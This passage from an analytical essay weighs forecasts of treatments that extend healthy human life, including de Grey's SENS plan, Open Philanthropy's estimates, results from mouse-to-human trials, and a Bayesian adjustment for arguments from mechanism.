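Even these findings are tentative. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) examined past forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them. Many are too vague to score, and few include probabilities. There is also usually no simple rule to compare them with, so a high success rate may only mean that the questions were easy. He found many of these problems in both Albright's and Fye's studies. Medicine has no better record of its own. In *Past speculations of the future*, Doos,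 Packer and Stevens (2016) searched for methods used to forecast health technologies 3 to 20 years ahead, and suggested that checking those methods against what happened might improve predictions.

### De Grey's list of repairs

Aubrey de Grey has an answer to Popper's problem, although he doesn't present it that way. He argues that nobody needs to predict how biologists will come to understand ageing, because they already know what has to be repaired. His plan, called Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), sorts the damage that builds up in an ageing body into seven kinds:

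- cells that die without being replaced
- cells that multiply when they shouldn't, as in cancer
- cells that should die but don't, including senescent cells
- mutations in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy
- waste that collects inside cells
- waste that collects between cells
- stiffening of the material that holds tissues together

For each kind of damage, de Grey proposes a repair, such as new stem cells for lost ones or drugs that kill senescent cells. He says the list is probably complete because biologists have added no new kind since the early 1980s. Damage takes decades to cause disease, so doctors could start repairs in middle age without knowing exactly how metabolism caused the damage. The first repairs wouldn't have to be perfect, because if they gave people another 20 or 30 years, researchers could use that time to develop better ones.

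In 2004 de Grey wrote for the BBC that every part of the plan should be working in mice within ten years, and perhaps in people ten years after that. Neither has happened. He has always said that the timing depends on money, and in those years he was asking for about $100 million a year. His SENS Foundation spent $5 million in 2014, according to Open Philanthropy's *Mechanisms of Aging* (2017). The missed dates are therefore weaker evidence against him than if he had received the money. But his forecast can't be tested until someone provides the funding, and the first large study to combine several such repairs in ordinary middle-aged mice began only in 2023, at another foundation he runs.

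Most specialists were unimpressed. In 2005, 28 of them replied in *EMBO Reports* that none of his proposed treatments had been shown to lengthen the life of any animal or person. They thought each would need decades of work, if it proved useful at all, and objected to presenting hopes as an engineering plan.

The same year, the magazine *Technology Review* and de Grey's own Methuselah Foundation offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". In July 2006 five judges, including the geneticist Craig Venter, decided that nobody had met the standard, though the magazine paid half the money to the biologist Preston Estep and his colleagues for the best attempt. The magazine's editor, Jason Pontin, concluded that the plan didn't persuade many knowledgeable scientists but wasn't demonstrably wrong.

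The judges' decision, which de Grey's supporters sometimes treat as a victory, is of little use to a funder, because a plan may well deserve learned debate whether its chance of success is 1% or 50%.

A forecaster could instead estimate the chance that each repair will work by some date. If all seven are necessary and their chances are independent, a 50% chance for each gives a 0.8% chance of having them all, and an 80% chance for each gives 21%. De Grey can fairly object that the repairs aren't independent, because progress in delivering genes or drugs to cells would help with several, and that three or four of them might be enough to add healthy years. His critics can object that nobody knows the most important number, which is how many years each repair would add.

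Killing senescent cells, one item on de Grey's list, has fared better since 2006 than the critics expected. Universities and drug companies now routinely study it, and it works in mice. This supports de Grey's judgment in choosing a promising target, but not the dates he predicted.

### Several healthy years by 2037

Open Philanthropy's report made a more modest forecast than de Grey's. It says that research in some areas, such as removing senescent cells, could plausibly add several years of healthy life within 10 to 20 years (between 2027 and 2037). Open Philanthropy expected larger gains to take several decades. Two scientific advisers with no background in ageing research spent about six weeks on the question. The report calls their estimates of the size of the gains very speculative, because the scientific literature didn't discuss how large the gains might be.

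"Could plausibly" is too vague to score, and the earliest date has not yet arrived. Still, the results so far are disappointing. Unity Biotechnology, which had raised $119 million when Open Philanthropy wrote its report, was the leading company in the field. After its first drug failed against arthritis of the knee, it turned to diabetic eye disease. In 2025 a trial narrowly failed to show that its second drug was about as good as the standard treatment, and the company then laid off its staff.

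University trials have used a pair of older drugs, dasatinib and quercetin. In a 2019 pilot study, 14 patients with a scarring lung disease could walk further after three weeks of treatment, but the study had no comparison group. In a randomised trial of 60 older women, published in 2024, the same pair had not clearly slowed the breakdown of bone after 20 weeks.

None of these trials could have shown an extra three years of healthy life, because they were too small and too short. Adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age, so people whose bodies were three years younger than their actual age would die at about 77% of the usual rate. If 10% of untreated volunteers would die within five years, a trial would need roughly 5,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if the benefit began immediately. Drugs usually take seven years to get from first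 human trial to approval, so researchers would probably need to start human trials of a suitable drug by about 2030 to meet the 2037 date with good evidence.

Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy made a forecast that can be checked. He gave at least a 93% chance that by 2067 no set of medical treatments will have been shown, in the conventional view of doctors, to add 25 years or more to the average life of healthy adults. The forecast excludes diet, exercise and existing treatments such as vaccines.

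That leaves at most a 7% chance of success in 50 years. If spending on the problem grows by 5% a year, the total will be about 11 times larger by then, which implies a tractability of about 0.03 in Cotton-Barratt's formula. That is close to Cotton-Barratt's own guess for ageing and far below the 0.56 that Constantin used, though Constantin's goal was much easier. Beckstead's wording also makes success harder, because showing that a treatment adds 25 years could take decades, so a treatment that works might exist in 2067 and still not count.

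Beckstead's forecast does not apply if something causes a historic acceleration in science, and he gives transformative AI as an example. AI has improved so much since 2017 that this exception may matter more than the forecast. Someone who thinks such an acceleration has a 50% chance can use Beckstead's 93% only for the case in which it doesn't happen.

### From mice to people

Much of the hope for treatments that remove senescent cells rests on experiments in which mice lived about 25% longer after losing some of these cells. The same percentage gain in people would add about 20 years to an American life expectancy of 79, so Open Philanthropy was already assuming that most of the effect would be lost when it estimated a gain of several years. The researchers had also engineered the mice's genes so that a drug would kill the cells, and doctors can't engineer patients' genes this way.

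Several other ways of lengthening a mouse's life have had at least a partial test in people.

| Change | Effect in mice | What happened in people |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | Males lived about 8% longer | No extra years free of disability among 19,114 healthy older people, and slightly more deaths |
| Rapamycin | About 9% longer for males and 14% for females, even when begun late in life | A drug that acts on the same pathway failed in a large trial against respiratory illness in older people |
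| A faulty receptor for growth hormone | More than a third longer in some experiments | People in Ecuador with a similar fault rarely get cancer or diabetes, but don't live longer |
| Canagliflozin, a diabetes drug | Males lived about 14% longer | Drugs of this type reduce deaths in some patients with diabetes, heart failure or kidney disease |

The aspirin trial is the most direct of these tests, because it measured how long healthy people lived without dementia or lasting disability. It lasted less than five years, so it could have missed a slow benefit, but its results give no reason to expect one. The people in Ecuador are also informative, because they have lived with the change all their lives. Many of them died of accidents, seizures or alcohol, so their circumstances may partly explain why they did not live longer. Even so, a change that makes mice live a third longer clearly needn't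 do the same for people.

Canagliflozin is the most hopeful case, but it is weak evidence about forecasting. Companies developed this type of drug for diabetes, and researchers only later tested canagliflozin's effect on the lifespan of mice. Nobody has shown that these drugs lengthen the lives of healthy people.

Eating less lengthens the lives of many mice, but two long studies gave conflicting results on whether it does so in monkeys. In a two-year human trial, people who ate about 12% fewer calories had lower blood pressure and cholesterol. Open Philanthropy guessed that such a diet wouldn't radically extend healthy life, though it might help substantially.

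No treatment that lengthens the lives of mice has yet been shown to do the same for healthy people. Researchers have tested almost none of them in people for long enough to find out, so this doesn't mean the success rate is zero. A funder should allow for much smaller effects in people, but the record is too short to estimate precisely how much smaller.

### When an argument from mechanism has earned its place

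De Grey and other optimists say that base rates are irrelevant when someone understands how a treatment will work. Heckler's officials had an argument of that kind for an HIV vaccine in 1984, because scientists had isolated the virus and could grow it in bulk, and similar steps had led to vaccines against polio and measles. There is still no HIV vaccine 42 years later. Scientists had the same kind of argument for a Covid-19 vaccine in 2020, when they had the virus's genetic code and knew which of its proteins to target, and several vaccines followed in about a year.

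Most people recover from COVID-19, which shows that the immune system can defeat the virus, and a vaccine only has to prepare it. But almost nobody clears HIV without help. HIV also mutates quickly and inserts itself into the genes of the cells it infects. *Background on AIDS Virus* itself explained that such viruses turn their genetic material into DNA and use the cell's machinery to make their proteins. A careful forecaster could have given an HIV vaccine a lower chance of success for these reasons, although the decisive fact is much easier to pick out afterwards.

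Heart drugs show the same contrast. Some people inherit a faulty version of a gene called PCSK9 and have low cholesterol and few heart attacks throughout their lives. Drugs that block the protein this gene makes were approved in 2015 and do prevent heart attacks. Torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol, as its developers intended, but the theory about what this would do for patients was wrong. Pfizer stopped its large trial in 2006 because more patients were dying with the drug than without it.

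Someone could choose such examples to support either side, so it is better to ask how often arguments of a given kind accompany success and how often they accompany failure. Bayes' rule then gives the correction:

*new odds of success = old odds × (share of successes with such an argument ÷ share of failures with one)*

Almost every drug that enters a trial has a plausible mechanism, because nobody would pay for the trial otherwise. If 95% of successful candidates and 90% of failures had one, learning that a new candidate has a plausible mechanism would raise its chance of approval from 7.9% to only 8.3%. Human genetic evidence is much rarer and separates successes from failures far better, raising the chance to about 19% on Minikel and colleagues' figures.

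An argument from mechanism has justified departing from the base rate, at least when it rests on evidence from people and someone has counted how often such evidence turned out to be right. The case for treating ageing has little such support so far. Its best evidence comes from mice, and the people in Ecuador, who come closest to a natural human experiment, don't live longer. If a funder guessed that a drug's odds of approval double when it lengthens the lives of mice, its chance of being approved for one disease would rise from 7.9% to about 15%. The chance that it delays most diseases of old age by ten years would be far smaller.
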